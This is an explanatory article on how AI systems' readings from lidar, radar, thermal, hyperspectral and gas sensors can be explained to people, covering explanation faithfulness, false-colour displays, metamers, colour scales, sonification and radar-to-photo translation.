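# Explaining to people what AI systems perceive through sensors that humans lack

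## What the sensors measure and what an explanation must convey

Many AI systems now use measurements that human senses cannot provide. Driverless cars find distances with laser pulses and speeds with radar, satellites record the ground in hundreds of narrow bands of light and infrared, and electronic noses detect gases that people cannot smell. Researchers call each kind of input a modality. Explaining one of these systems means telling a person what it detected and why it responded as it did, and most methods for doing so were developed around ordinary photographs. Höhl, Obadic and colleagues (2024) make this point about satellite and aerial data in *Opening the Black-Box*. They estimated that papers using machine learning in that field outnumbered papers explaining it by about 70 to one.

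### One person, four records

Suppose a person is walking along the edge of an unlit road at night, 20 metres away. A human observer relies on visible light reflected from the person, so they see a vague shape, or nothing until headlights arrive. A lidar sends out its own laser pulses and times their reflections, producing a roughly body-shaped cluster of points in space, without colour or facial features. A radar sends out radio waves, and its processor reduces the echoes to a few reflections, each with a distance, a direction, a strength and a speed towards or away from the antenna. The swinging arms and legs add a spread of other speeds around that of the torso, which engineers call micro-Doppler. A thermal camera passively records the infrared radiation that warm bodies emit, so the person appears as a bright figure against a cooler verge, whatever the lighting.

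In *R-LiViT*, Mirlach, Wan and colleagues (2025) recorded almost this scene, without the radar, at three intersections in two German cities by day and by night. The team labelled e-scooters in the camera images but not in the lidar data, because an e-scooter returned too few laser points, on average, for a reliable label. They also labelled objects in the lidar data only up to 50 metres away, though the colour camera reached further. The thermal camera has the strongest case in darkness and fog. *Descriptor* (2026), which documents a road dataset from the infrared-sensor maker Lynred, rates thermal sensing above both human vision and colour cameras in those conditions. Lynred has an interest in that rating, but physics supports it at night, because a thermal camera detects the infrared radiation that warm bodies emit and needs no other light.

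### From measurement to network input

A lidar measures distance by timing how long light takes to reach an object and return. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance, so light that returns after about 133 billionths of a second has reflected off something 20 metres away. *Sense Smarter, Think Better*, a survey of sensing technologies by Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026), notes that some lidars instead compare the phase of outgoing and returning light. The distance and the direction of the beam together give the point's position, so each reading becomes a row of four numbers: three coordinates in metres and a reflection strength. For the person by the road, a row might be (18.2, −8.3, 0.9, 0.12). A full sweep produces a long list of these rows, called a point cloud, which has no natural order and becomes sparser with distance. Some networks take the list directly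 and are designed to give the same result whatever the order of the points. Others use voxels, which are small boxes that software divides the space into. The software stores a summary of the points in each box, though most boxes are empty.

Radar takes more arithmetic. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) describes the scheme that modern car radars use. The radar transmits a rapid series of chirps, radio signals whose frequency sweeps steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has changed, and the difference between the echo's frequency and the outgoing one grows with the distance of the object.

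The radar measures speed by comparing the phase of the echo from one chirp to the next. If an object approaches at speed v and the chirps are a time T apart, the phase shifts by 4πvT/λ between chirps, where λ is the wavelength. With a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres and chirps 50 millionths of a second apart, a person walking towards the radar at 1.4 metres per second moves 0.07 millimetres between chirps. This shifts the phase by about 13 degrees, which is easy to measure. Phase differences between neighbouring antennas give the direction. The raw record is therefore a block of numbers with three axes (samples within a chirp, successive chirps, and antennas). A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, converts these axes into distance, speed and angle.

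Networks receive this block at different stages of reduction. The classifier in *DeepReflecs* (2020) takes only a list of reflections, of any length, each with its range, radial velocity, azimuth angle and radar cross section, a measure of how strongly the object reflects. Other networks take the whole block, which designers usually flatten into two-dimensional views, such as distance against angle, because it is so large. *Deep learning for radar data exploitation of autonomous vehicle* (2022) surveys several ways to do this. In *Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks*, Sun, Servadei and colleagues (2022) counted people in a room from range-Doppler grids, which plot distance against speed. Each antenna contributed four grids per frame, because the values are complex numbers with a real and an imaginary part and the team computed speed at both a coarse and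 a fine resolution. Before that step, they subtracted the average over all chirps, which removes walls and furniture but would also remove a person who stood perfectly still.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is carried on an aircraft or satellite and points sideways at the ground. It keeps transmitting as the platform moves, and a processor combines the echoes from many positions as though one very long antenna had received them. *Explainable, Physics Aware, Trustworthy AI Paradigm Shift for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Datcu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a two-dimensional map of complex reflectivity, in which every pixel holds a strength and a phase. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) discusses networks that process the real and imaginary parts of these values together. Other networks keep only the brightness.

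Shown as brightness, the map looks misleadingly like a black-and-white photograph. Datcu and colleagues give the example of a single bridge over calm water that appears as several parallel bright lines, as if there were several bridges. One line comes from waves that bounce straight back off the bridge, the next from waves that bounce off both bridge and water, and the rest from waves that bounce three or more times. Each extra bounce lengthens the path, so the processor places that echo farther away. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0*, assessed 115 models relevant to SAR and warn that AI models trained only on optical data may also fail to distinguish an object's appearance from the way it scatters radar.

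A hyperspectral camera measures reflected light, as the eye does, but in much narrower bands and at wavelengths well beyond red. *Hyperspectral Imaging* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical range as 380 to 2,500 nanometres, with visible light at roughly 400 to 700, and the common width of a band as 5 to 10 nanometres. The reading for one pixel is a spectrum of a hundred or more numbers, each the share of incoming light that the surface reflected in that band. For a healthy leaf, the value might be 0.05 in red light and 0.45 just beyond red, where the eye detects almost nothing. A patch of green paint could match the leaf in every visible band but differ from it just beyond red.

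Software calculates those shares from the detector's raw counts. It first converts the counts to radiance, the light that arrived at the sensor, and then to reflectance by correcting for the illumination and, in images taken from the air or from orbit, for the gases and haze between the sensor and the ground. Together, the spectra of all the pixels form a cube with two axes of space and one of wavelength. A network may take one spectrum as a sequence, or a small block of the cube so that it also uses neighbouring pixels.

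Electronic noses are an odd case because people do have a sense of smell. *Current Opportunities and Trends in the Gas Sensor Market* (Mor, Gunay and colleagues, 2025) describes them as arrays of partly specific sensors, each of which responds to many gases in different degrees. A reading is usually the relative change in a signal. If a gas lowers a sensor's electrical resistance from 100 units to 70, the reading is 0.30. One reading does little to identify a gas, so the network has to use the pattern across the array, which has far fewer sensors than the hundreds of receptors in a biological nose. Sensors also take time to respond and recover, and the network may receive a curve of each sensor's signal over that time. The curves drift as the sensor materials change, so a shift in one curve may come from the sensor rather than the air. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (Liang, 2026)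 lists smell among the understudied modalities. People cannot smell some of the compounds, and the curves do not evoke the smell of the others.

### Three separate gaps

People lack the sense organs to perceive some of what sensors measure, such as the phase of a radar echo. This sense gap is only part of the difficulty. There is also an embedding gap, because the model's layers turn the sensor reading into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input internally. In the people counter of Sun and colleagues, the grids for a frame become 32 numbers, none of which has to stand for a distance or a speed. Even an engineer who could read range-Doppler grids at a glance would still face this gap. There may be a word gap as well, where the model separates two groups of inputs and human language has no term for the difference.

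The other two gaps can remain in full even when there is no sense gap, as with an ordinary photograph, which anyone can look at. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) concerns networks that predict how authentic an image will seem to people. It highlights the known problem that models that perform about equally well can yield different explanations, even when their predictions or internal representations agree. What the models take from the pictures therefore remains in dispute, even though everyone involved can see them.

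Putting a model's internal state into words can lose a substantial part of it, even when the input is text that any reader can follow. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) examines a method from the AI company Anthropic in which one copy of a language model describes an internal state in a few English fragments and a second copy tries to rebuild the state from them. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the rebuilt states captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. It is unclear how much of the loss comes from a lack of suitable words, because four or five short fragments would lose something in any vocabulary.

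A door that opens when a laser rangefinder reads less than two metres relies on a sense that people lack, but it has no embedding, and "nearer than two metres" describes its behaviour completely. A network that tells cats from dogs in photographs has an embedding gap, although the words "cat" and "dog" fit its output well. A buyer can often tell two white paints apart without a word for either, and no model is involved.

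The distinction matters because fixing one gap can leave the others unchanged. Turning a radar return into a picture or a sound gives people something they can perceive, although some information is lost (a screen with three colour channels cannot carry hundreds of bands). But people learn nothing from it about the 32 numbers. Describing those numbers does not give anyone a radar sense either, and philosophers have long disputed whether any description could.

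None of this assumes that an AI system has conscious experience. "Perceive" here means measuring and computing, and an account of the computation can be right or wrong whether or not the system is conscious. Šekrst and Geld warn against treating fluent English about a model's internal state as evidence of a subject whose thoughts it expresses.

### Explanation, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is a claim about why a model gave a certain output, together with evidence for the claim. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) adds that the claim must be verifiable, meaning there must be a method that the intended audience accepts as adequate for checking whether the claim describes the model's behaviour accurately. The audience matters when a sensor is unfamiliar, because a plot of echo strength against distance may settle a question for a radar engineer but not for a driver.

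Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to stop confusing two merits such a claim can have. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it convinces people. Their example is a system with an extra component trained on human-written explanations to produce similar text about the model's decisions. Its output will sound right, but nothing in its training ties it to the reasons for the decision. They also hold that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

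Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the input and observing the output, but the tests do not always agree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several. The sufficiency test keeps only the parts of the input identified in the explanation and checks that the model's score for its answer does not fall. The comprehensiveness test deletes those parts and checks that the score does fall. For example, a radar model might report a person with a score of 0.95 whenever it detects either the echo of a torso or the micro-Doppler of moving legs, while the explanation mentions only the torso. With only the torso kept, the score stays at 0.95, so the explanation does perfectly on sufficiency. With the torso deleted, the score is still 0.95 because the model detects the legs, so the explanation fails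 on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues show that tests like these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that anyone choosing a test must justify the choice by the explanation's purpose. Strict faithfulness is probably unattainable anyway. Jacovi and Goldberg call for degrees of faithfulness, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

Plausibility is not a substitute for such tests, even with photographs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), experiments with misleading shortcuts in the training images showed that a plausible explanation was not necessarily faithful to the model. One training method made models more robust to the shortcuts but made their explanations less faithful. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026) likewise argues that a convincing heatmap over a map or satellite image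 can help to diagnose a model but does not demonstrate faithfulness.

When the input is a picture, checking whether an explanation looks plausible is an easy way to spot possible errors. *SpecReX* (2025) mentions explanations which showed that brain-scan models had mistaken eyeballs for tumours. A person who knows what an eyeball looks like can catch that mistake by looking at the highlighted part of the scan. *SpecReX* deals with Raman spectra, which record how molecules shift the wavelength of laser light, so its explanations highlight part of a jagged curve. Domain experts have to judge these explanations, and even they may be unable to, because the method may highlight a spectral feature of a disease that nobody has yet described. An explanation that looks wrong could therefore reflect either a fault in the model or a real feature that experts don't yet know about.

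With radar images, laypeople are more likely both to suspect errors that aren't there and to miss real ones. If a heatmap over the SAR image of the bridge highlights a bright line on open water, a layperson will suspect an error, although the line is a genuine double-bounce echo of the bridge. The same person will probably accept a heatmap that highlights a compact bright spot on a road, although car radars also produce ghost objects. *Anchor-Based AI Approach for Pre-Crash Object Detection Utilizing Micro-Doppler Signatures* (2026) lists this problem alongside detections that fluctuate from frame to frame. To check either heatmap, the person needs a map, a second instrument or a calculation of what the echo should be, because looking more closely at the image does not help.

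Engert and colleagues built a calculation of that kind for cars. Their program takes a network's estimate of a vehicle's position, size and heading, uses physics to calculate which reflections such a vehicle should return, and compares them with the reflections the radar recorded. Correcting the network's headings this way made them about 19 percent more accurate on 1,192 real radar frames. They call the procedure a plausibility assessment, by which they mean that it checks physical consistency, not whether a person would be convinced. It tests the network's answer rather than an explanation of that answer, so a heading that passes may still depend on a chance pattern in the training data.

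## Showing sensor data as colour, shape and sound

Software can help people understand what sensors detect by turning the readings into images or sounds. Someone has to choose which numbers become colours, positions or tones, and that choice limits what people can notice. The choice is hardest with hyperspectral images, which have far more bands than a screen has colour channels.

### From many bands to three channels

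The most direct method is to assign three bands to the screen's red, green and blue channels, one band to each. If the bands are themselves red, green and blue light, the result is close to a photograph. If at least one band lies outside the visible range, the result is called a false-colour image. Vegetation is commonly displayed with near infrared as red, red as green and green as blue, which makes healthy leaves look bright red.

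Li, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *CSNR and JMIM Based Spectral Band Selection for Reducing Metamerism*, searched 128 bands between 450 and 950 nanometres for three to use in driving. They looked for bands that separated materials well, shared little information and gave strong contrast, and chose those centred at 497, 607 and 895 nanometres. They combined each with its neighbours to get a brighter and steadier image. They used the 895-nanometre band, which people cannot see, as the blue channel. Many fabrics that look as dark as the road reflect strongly at that wavelength, so pedestrians' clothes appeared blue.

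Li and colleagues measured the gain with ΔE, the distance between two colours in a space designed so that equal distances look about equally different. People can generally notice a ΔE above 1. Across 19 comparisons of clothing or a motorbike with asphalt, the average ΔE rose from 12.37 in the ordinary colour image to 42.88 in the false-colour one. For one piece of clothing, it rose from 5.21 to 86.24. But the difference between a green and a red traffic light fell from 102.12 to 40.24, and a yellow road line lost about half its contrast with the asphalt. Both differences are still easy to see, but they shrank because road signals are designed for the colours that human eyes distinguish, and the false-colour image uses one of its three channels for something else. The team calculated all these figures and did not test whether drivers would find pedestrians faster.

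If the column x holds a pixel's spectrum as B numbers, one for each band, the displayed colour is y = Wx, where W is a grid of weights with three rows and B columns. Choosing three bands is the simple case in which each row of W contains a single 1 and is otherwise zero.

Principal component analysis calculates the weights from the image itself. The software averages the spectra of all the pixels and subtracts that average from each one. It then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and then a third at right angles to both. *Color Constancy in Hyperspectral Imaging via Reduced Spectral Spaces* (2026) writes the result as z = Uᵀ(p − μ), where p is the pixel's spectrum, μ is the average spectrum and the columns of U are the chosen directions. With three directions, z has three numbers, which the software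 scales to the screen's range and shows as red, green and blue.

This method draws on every band, but the directions with the most variation are not necessarily the most important. The first direction often records little more than sunlight and shade, which change all the bands together. A few pixels of an unusual mineral add almost nothing to the total variation, so they may not show up. The colours also have no fixed meaning. Liao, Qian and Tang (2017) write in *Constrained Manifold Learning for Hyperspectral Imagery Visualization* that most methods that adapt to the data give the same material different colours in different images, and that red grass or a yellow sea confuses people.

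Software can produce natural colours by imitating the eye. *Hyperspectral Imaging and Analysis for Sparse Reconstruction and Recognition* (Khan, 2014) sets out the standard calculation, which uses three curves published by the International Commission on Illumination. The curves describe how a standard human observer responds to each wavelength. The software multiplies the spectrum by each curve and adds up the results over all wavelengths, giving three totals called X, Y and Z. A fixed three-by-three matrix then converts these totals to screen colours. For example, the red channel is 3.2406X − 1.5372Y − 0.4986Z.

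The curves are almost zero outside visible light, so this display leaves out the infrared bands. Some designers stretch the curves across the sensor's whole range so that infrared also affects the colour, but Liao and colleagues found that this suits only some sensors. Khan considers false colour good enough for satellite images, where the viewer wants to tell water from vegetation or roads, but prefers natural colour for objects photographed from the ground.

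Designers disagree on how to score these displays. In *Visualization of Hyperspectral Images Using Moving Least Squares*, Liao, Chen and Qian (2018) took colours from an ordinary photograph of the same place and measured how far each display departed from that photograph. On a 224-band scene of Moffett Field in California, their method had an error of 19.07, compared with 58.50 for the stretched curves. But the photograph itself would have an error of zero, even though it contains no infrared. They also measured entropy, which is higher when the pixel values in the finished image are more varied, so random noise would raise it too. Neither measure tests whether people can learn anything from the image.

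### Metamers and lost dimensions

Two different spectra that look identical once reduced to three channels are called metamers. Every display described so far produces them, however well the designer chose the weights. W has only three rows, so its output can vary in at most three independent ways. The spectrum can therefore change in at least B − 3 independent ways without changing the colour, or 221 for a 224-band sensor. Subtracting an average first, as in principal component analysis, does not change this number.

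The eye also reduces a spectrum to three values. In *Digital Color Imaging*, Sharma and Trussell model the three types of cone cell as three weighted sums over a spectrum of N samples. They split any spectrum into a part that determines its colour and a part, in a space of N − 3 dimensions, that has no effect on the cones. Changing the second part gives a metamer, a different spectrum that looks the same colour, provided that the new spectrum contains no negative amounts of light. Screens rely on this to match the yellow of a lemon with red and green light, although the lemon's spectrum is quite different.

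Suppose a sensor records blue, green, red and near infrared light, and a designer who wants to use all four bands shows the average of red and near infrared as red, green as green and blue as blue. The table lists two surfaces and their vegetation index, which is (near infrared − red) / (near infrared + red). The index is high for healthy leaves because they absorb red light and reflect near infrared.

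| | Blue | Green | Red | Near infrared | Colour on screen (red, green, blue) | Vegetation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | +0.67 |
| Surface B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | −0.67 |

Both surfaces appear as the same dull brown, although only surface A could be a leaf. Reducing four bands to three colour channels has lost the difference between red and near infrared, because moving any amount from one to the other leaves their average unchanged. Every spectrum of the form (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 − t, 0.3 + t) has this colour, and its index is t/0.3. As t runs from −0.3 to 0.3, the index takes every value from −1 to +1, so a viewer cannot infer anything about the index from the brown.

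The usual false-colour display for vegetation would make the two surfaces easy to tell apart, showing A as mostly red and B as mostly green. But it leaves out the blue band, so two surfaces that differ only in blue would look the same. A designer can choose which differences to lose, and the right choice depends on what the viewer is looking for.

*MIA* (2026) presents software for exploring spectral images in biology that uses an alternative to weighted sums. It arranges the spectra in a space of few dimensions, with similar ones close together, and colours each pixel by its position there. Such a map can bend and stretch, but it must still give some different spectra the same colour if it is continuous (a small enough change in the spectrum makes only a small change in the colour) and the spectra fill an open region of more than three dimensions, in which every band can vary a little independently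 of the others. This follows from invariance of domain, a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which rules out a continuous one-to-one map from such a region into three dimensions.

Any continuous map from four-band spectra to three-channel colours must give some different spectra the same colour. This follows from Brouwer's theorem that a continuous one-to-one map from an open region of n dimensions into a space of n dimensions always produces another open region. Suppose a continuous map gave every spectrum a different colour. Three-dimensional colour space can be placed inside a four-dimensional space as a flat slice, like a sheet of paper in a room, so the theorem would require the colours to form an open four-dimensional region. But the slice cannot contain such a region because it has no thickness in the fourth direction.

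One-to-one maps do exist if similar readings can have very different colours. For example, interleaving the digits of several bands into one long number loses no information in theory. But even slight noise in one band could then change the colour completely, and a screen with 256 levels per channel can show only about 16.8 million colours.

### How much is lost in practice

The figure of 221 lost dimensions overstates how much information is lost, because real spectra do not fill all 224. Most materials reflect neighbouring wavelengths in similar amounts, so adjacent bands often record much the same information. Surface B in the table is unusual in this respect, because few common materials reflect strongly in red and hardly at all just beyond it. *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction* (Fu, Souza and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that metamers are relatively rare in everyday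 surroundings.

They add that metamers matter a great deal in the tasks people buy spectral cameras for, such as telling blood from red paint or a tumour from skin of the same colour. One of their examples is a photograph of a real and a fake red pepper. A point on one has red, green and blue values of (86, 21, 10) and a point on the other (86, 21, 8), yet their spectra differ substantially in red light. A network trained to reconstruct full spectra from colour images predicted almost the same spectrum for both peppers, and both predictions were wrong.

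The spectra in ordinary real scenes can also vary in more than three dimensions. A satellite pixel often covers several materials, and its spectrum is then roughly the average of theirs, weighted by area. If five materials with sufficiently different spectra occur in all proportions, the mixtures vary in four independent ways, because the fifth share is whatever remains. Brouwer's theorem applies to these mixtures as it does to the full set of bands.

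A second reply is that a viewer can use several pictures. Each new set of three bands adds three numbers per pixel, so 75 pictures would cover all 224 bands. No viewer could hold 75 pictures in mind, but *MIA* describes an older program, Gerbil, that links the image to a display of the spectra, so that a user can move between a place in the scene and its full curve. For a single pixel, a plotted curve loses almost nothing. However, the Moffett Field scene has 326,151 pixels, and the user still needs a reason to inspect a particular one. If two materials have the same colour in the overview, it gives the user no reason to compare their curves. Interactive views therefore work best for checking a suspicion the user already has, perhaps because a network has marked the spot.

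### Point clouds and the choice of viewpoint

Lidar data suit human vision better, because three of the four numbers for each point are already a position in space. A screen is flat, so the software has to choose a viewpoint. For example, the point from the person by the road is (18.2, −8.3, 0.9, 0.12), where the first three numbers are its coordinates forward, to the left and upward. For a viewer at the origin looking straight ahead, the software divides the sideways and upward coordinates by the forward one. This puts the point at −8.3/18.2 = −0.46 horizontally and 0.9/18.2 = 0.05 vertically, which the software then scales to pixels. A point twice as far away in the same direction, at (36.4, −16.6, 1.8), lands in the same place, so the picture loses the distance that the lidar was built to measure.

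In a view from directly above, the software draws the point at (18.2, −8.3), which shows its distance along the ground but not its height. A pedestrian becomes a small cluster about as wide as a pair of shoulders, and a post or a shrub might look the same. Colour can show one of the missing values, either height or reflection strength. Colouring the points by height may distinguish the pedestrian from the shrub, but lane markings disappear because they are level with the road. Colouring them by reflection strength makes the markings stand out from the asphalt but no longer shows height.

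A display could show all four numbers for each lidar point by using hue for height and brightness for reflection strength, though this would make it somewhat harder to read. The number of dimensions is therefore less of an obstacle with lidar than with spectra. The main difficulty is that near points cover far ones, and a cluster that is obviously a person from one side may be unrecognisable from another. Rotating the view helps with both problems, since near points move across the screen faster than distant ones and the viewer sees depth from the motion. A single still image of a point cloud in a report or paper also calls for caution, because whoever made it chose the angle, probably after they knew what the object was.

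### How colour scales change what people read

Thermal images, radar grids and height maps often have a single number at each position. Dimension loss is not an issue here, but the software still has to assign a colour to each number. Radar shows how much can depend on that step. Suppose a lorry returns an echo 1,000 times as strong as a pedestrian's, and the screen has 256 levels of grey. If brightness is proportional to echo strength and the lorry is white, the pedestrian falls below the first step and is black. Engineers therefore usually plot the logarithm of the strength, in decibels. On a scale that covers 40 decibels below the lorry, the pedestrian is 30 decibels down and gets a dark but visible grey, about a quarter of the way up. (Some networks go much further and generate camera-like pictures from radar, which raises problems of its own.)

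Many scientific displays use a rainbow scale, running from blue through green and yellow to red, although visualisation specialists have long advised against it. Ware, Stone and Szafir (2023), in *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad*, list the three usual criticisms: the scale's brightness rises and falls irregularly, equal steps in the data do not look equal, and the separate hues suggest boundaries that the data do not contain. On a lidar image coloured by height, a change from green to yellow one metre above the road would make every adult pedestrian appear to be divided near the waist.

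All three had once argued against the rainbow scale. They changed their view partly because experiments had repeatedly found it the most accurate scale when people read a value from a key. It is easier to find a particular orange on a key than a particular shade of grey. They also note that people detect small features mainly through differences in brightness, so a scale of steadily increasing brightness would be better for showing a faint warm figure against a slightly cooler wall.

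*Rainbow Colormaps*, by Reda, provides the clearest evidence that a colour scale changes what people notice. In the first of three online experiments, 68 people saw sets of six maps of artificial data and picked the map in each set that did not belong. Four maps came from the same underlying pattern, a fifth differed in its overall layout, and a sixth differed in small, bean-shaped details. Choosing either the fifth or the sixth counted as correct. Reda had adjusted these two differences in advance, using a different colour scale, so that people found each about equally often when it appeared alone. The map with the different layout accounted for 87.2% of correct answers with a rainbow scale, but 50.2% with shades of a single blue.

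Reda attributes this to people seeing a rainbow as a set of named colours. They can follow the outline of the red region or the green one, which reveals the layout, but they overlook small variations within a colour. The scales in that experiment also differed in brightness, so Reda repeated it with three scales that all brightened steadily but passed through different numbers of hues. The share of correct answers based on layout rose from about half with the fewest hues to 78.7% with the most. The colourful scales in the first experiment also helped people to find one of the two odd maps more often, so banning such scales outright would lose that benefit. However, Reda cites an earlier study of artery images, in which medical students found more of the regions linked to heart disease when the scale was not a rainbow.

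In the third experiment, people could switch between two scales by pressing a key. Frequent switchers, who made up half the participants, found the odd map 63.7% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the half who seldom or never switched. This supports the idea that repeated views recover more, but people chose whether to switch. Frequent switchers also spent longer on each set, 23.3 seconds instead of 16.4, and may have tried harder. The two groups did almost equally well on simple attention checks, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

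*Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) offers a way to test a colour scale against a particular dataset before anyone looks at the result. It models the visible change at a point as how quickly the scale changes colour at that value, multiplied by how steeply the data change there. A radar engineer could use such a measure to check whether the weak echoes of interest fall in a part of the scale where the colours barely change. In simulations of two tasks from earlier experiments, the paper's measures were consistent with how people had performed.

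### Data as sound

Sonification turns data into sound. *Exploring blazars through sonification* (2025), which applies it to a type of highly variable galaxy, requires the conversion to be systematic, objective and reproducible, so a melody that a composer wrote after looking at the data would not qualify. The most common technique, according to *SoniMet* (2026), is parameter mapping, in which each data value sets a property of a sound. The property is usually pitch, because people can hear small changes in it.

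The readings of an electronic nose, for example, can be turned into sound. If a sensor's reading x, between 0 and 1, sets a tone's frequency to 220 × 2^(2x) hertz, a reading of 0.30 gives about 333 hertz and 0.40 gives about 383 hertz, a little over two semitones higher. The formula uses a power of two because people hear equal ratios of frequency as equal musical steps, so a rise of 0.10 sounds like the same step anywhere on the scale. Eight sensors would produce eight tones at once, and a listener might learn to recognise the chord of a particular gas. The chord would drift out of tune as the sensors aged, even if the air stayed the same.

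Some radar signals can be played as sound without such a formula. For the person walking towards the radar at 1.4 metres per second, the phase shift between chirps amounts to roughly 718 full turns per second, which a loudspeaker plays as a 718 hertz tone, well within human hearing. A foot swinging forward at 4 metres per second adds a brief tone near 2,050 hertz, so a walk sounds like a steady note with a rhythm on top. A single loudspeaker also loses the direction of movement, because it plays the same note whether the phase turns forwards or backwards. A person walking away would sound just like one approaching at the same speed.

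Sound has some advantages for signals that change over time. *SoniMet* mentions that listeners can follow several streams at once and pick out a weak signal in noise, as people do with one voice at a crowded party. Sound is a poor substitute for an image, though, because the eye can move back and forth between two places in an image. *Metrics sonification* (2024), which turns publication records into sound, repeats the warning that a mapping may seem arbitrary to listeners. For example, a designer could just as well represent a high gas concentration with a low note as with a high note.

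There is less evidence that sonification helps than there is for colour scales. *Research on access, use and effective exploration* (2023), a paper on astronomical data, mentions earlier tests in which people detected signals better with sight and hearing together than with one sense. Detecting a signal is easier than working out what caused it, and a person who hears a note with a rhythm on top still has to learn that it means somebody is walking.

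### The input and what the model takes from it

Software computes nearly all these displays from the sensor readings alone, without using the network. Two networks might both map vegetation from the four-band sensor, one by comparing near infrared with red, as the vegetation index does, and the other by relying on an accidental link between vegetation and haze in the blue band of its training images. The false-colour picture of a field would be the same for both, so even an expert couldn't tell from it which network was which.

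The picture can even mislead someone judging the network. If surfaces A and B lie side by side, the viewer sees a single brown patch. A network that receives all four bands may correctly draw a boundary between A and B, and the viewer may well take that for a mistake.

In some systems, the display people see is also the model's input. *Beyond RGB* (2026) describes a method for giving hyperspectral data to multimodal language models, which accept images and text, without retraining them. The method converts each hyperspectral image into a natural-colour picture, a second picture made from principal components and a written report of measurements. The instructions tell the model to look at the natural-colour picture first and to consult the other two when it needs spectral or numerical evidence. A person can inspect the same pictures and report to see exactly what the model received, but cannot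 tell from them whether its answer depended on a colour in one of the pictures or a number in the report.

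## Generating camera-like pictures from radar and infrared data

Some software generates a picture that resembles a photograph from sensor data, rather than just recolouring the data. Researchers do this mostly with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), because its images are hard to read without training. Experts learn to read them by comparing them with photographs of the same places. *Reciprocal Translation between SAR and Optical Remote Sensing Images* (2019) proposed training a network on such pairs, so that people who know nothing about radar could understand the main content of a SAR image.

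### Why radar images mislead untrained viewers

SAR images look grainy even over uniform ground. Meyer (2025), in *Spaceborne Synthetic Aperture Radar*, explains that a pixel covering 10 by 10 metres combines thousands of small echoes with different phases. The echoes mostly reinforce one another in some pixels and mostly cancel in others, which produces the grain, called speckle. If a meadow's average brightness is σ, the probability density of a pixel's brightness I is (1/σ)exp(−I/σ). About one pixel in ten is less than a tenth as bright as the average, and about one in seven is more than twice as bright. A viewer used to photographs might mistake these differences for shrubs or stones.

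Radar images also distort shapes. The radar places each echo by its travel time, so the top of a tall object, which is closer to the antenna than the base, appears shifted towards the radar, an effect called layover. If a radar looks down at a 50-metre tower from 30 degrees off vertical, the top is about 43 metres closer to the antenna than the base. The image therefore places the top about 87 metres from the base along the ground, or nearly nine pixels away. Mountaintops can also appear in front of their lower slopes. Meyer notes that a more slanted view reduces layover but lengthens the shadows behind mountains, so no single angle avoids both.

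A dark area in a photograph is usually a dark-coloured surface or a shadow, but in a SAR image it is often a smooth surface, such as calm water, which reflects the radar pulse away from the antenna. Rough surfaces look brighter, and brighter still when wet, according to the Alaska Satellite Facility's *Common questions and answers about Synthetic Aperture Radar*. Rain can therefore brighten a ploughed field in a radar image while making the soil look darker to the eye.

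Whether a surface counts as rough depends on the radar's wavelength λ. By the rule Meyer gives, a surface is rough if its height varies by more than λ/(32 cos θ), where θ is the pulse's angle of arrival, measured from vertical. At 40 degrees, this threshold is about 1.3 millimetres for a 3.1-centimetre wavelength and 1 centimetre for a 24-centimetre one. A gravel yard whose height varies by 5 millimetres could therefore be bright in an image taken at the shorter wavelength and dark in one taken at the longer wavelength.

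In a 2004 test, Lohmann, Jacobsen and colleagues had three people interpret SAR images taken from aircraft. Two were skilled at making maps from aerial images, and the third had little experience with SAR. The results in *Proceedings, XXth congress (Part 3)* show that the interpreters generally recognised built-up areas and roads in open country but could not reliably tell arable land from grassland.

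### How a model learns the translation

A translation model usually learns from pairs of images of the same place. In *SAR-TopoGuard*, Sarkar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 5,000 pairs from SEN1-2, a public collection. Each pair contains a SAR image and a colour satellite image of the same square of ground, 2.56 kilometres on a side.

One of these models, Pix2Pix, is a widely used design with two networks. The generator turns a radar image x into a colour picture G(x). The discriminator receives the radar image with either the real photograph or the generated picture and learns to tell which it has received. The generator's loss, which training tries to reduce, is

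L = A + 100 × |y − G(x)|

where y is the real photograph and the bars stand for the average absolute difference between the two pictures. A is large when the discriminator recognises the picture as generated. The generator therefore has to match the photograph and also look real.

Many newer systems use diffusion. During training, software mixes random noise ε into the photograph y to give √a·y + √(1−a)·ε, where a is the share of the photograph that remains. The network receives this mixture along with the radar image and estimates the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that estimate. To translate a new radar image, the software starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Different starting noise can produce a different picture from the same radar image.

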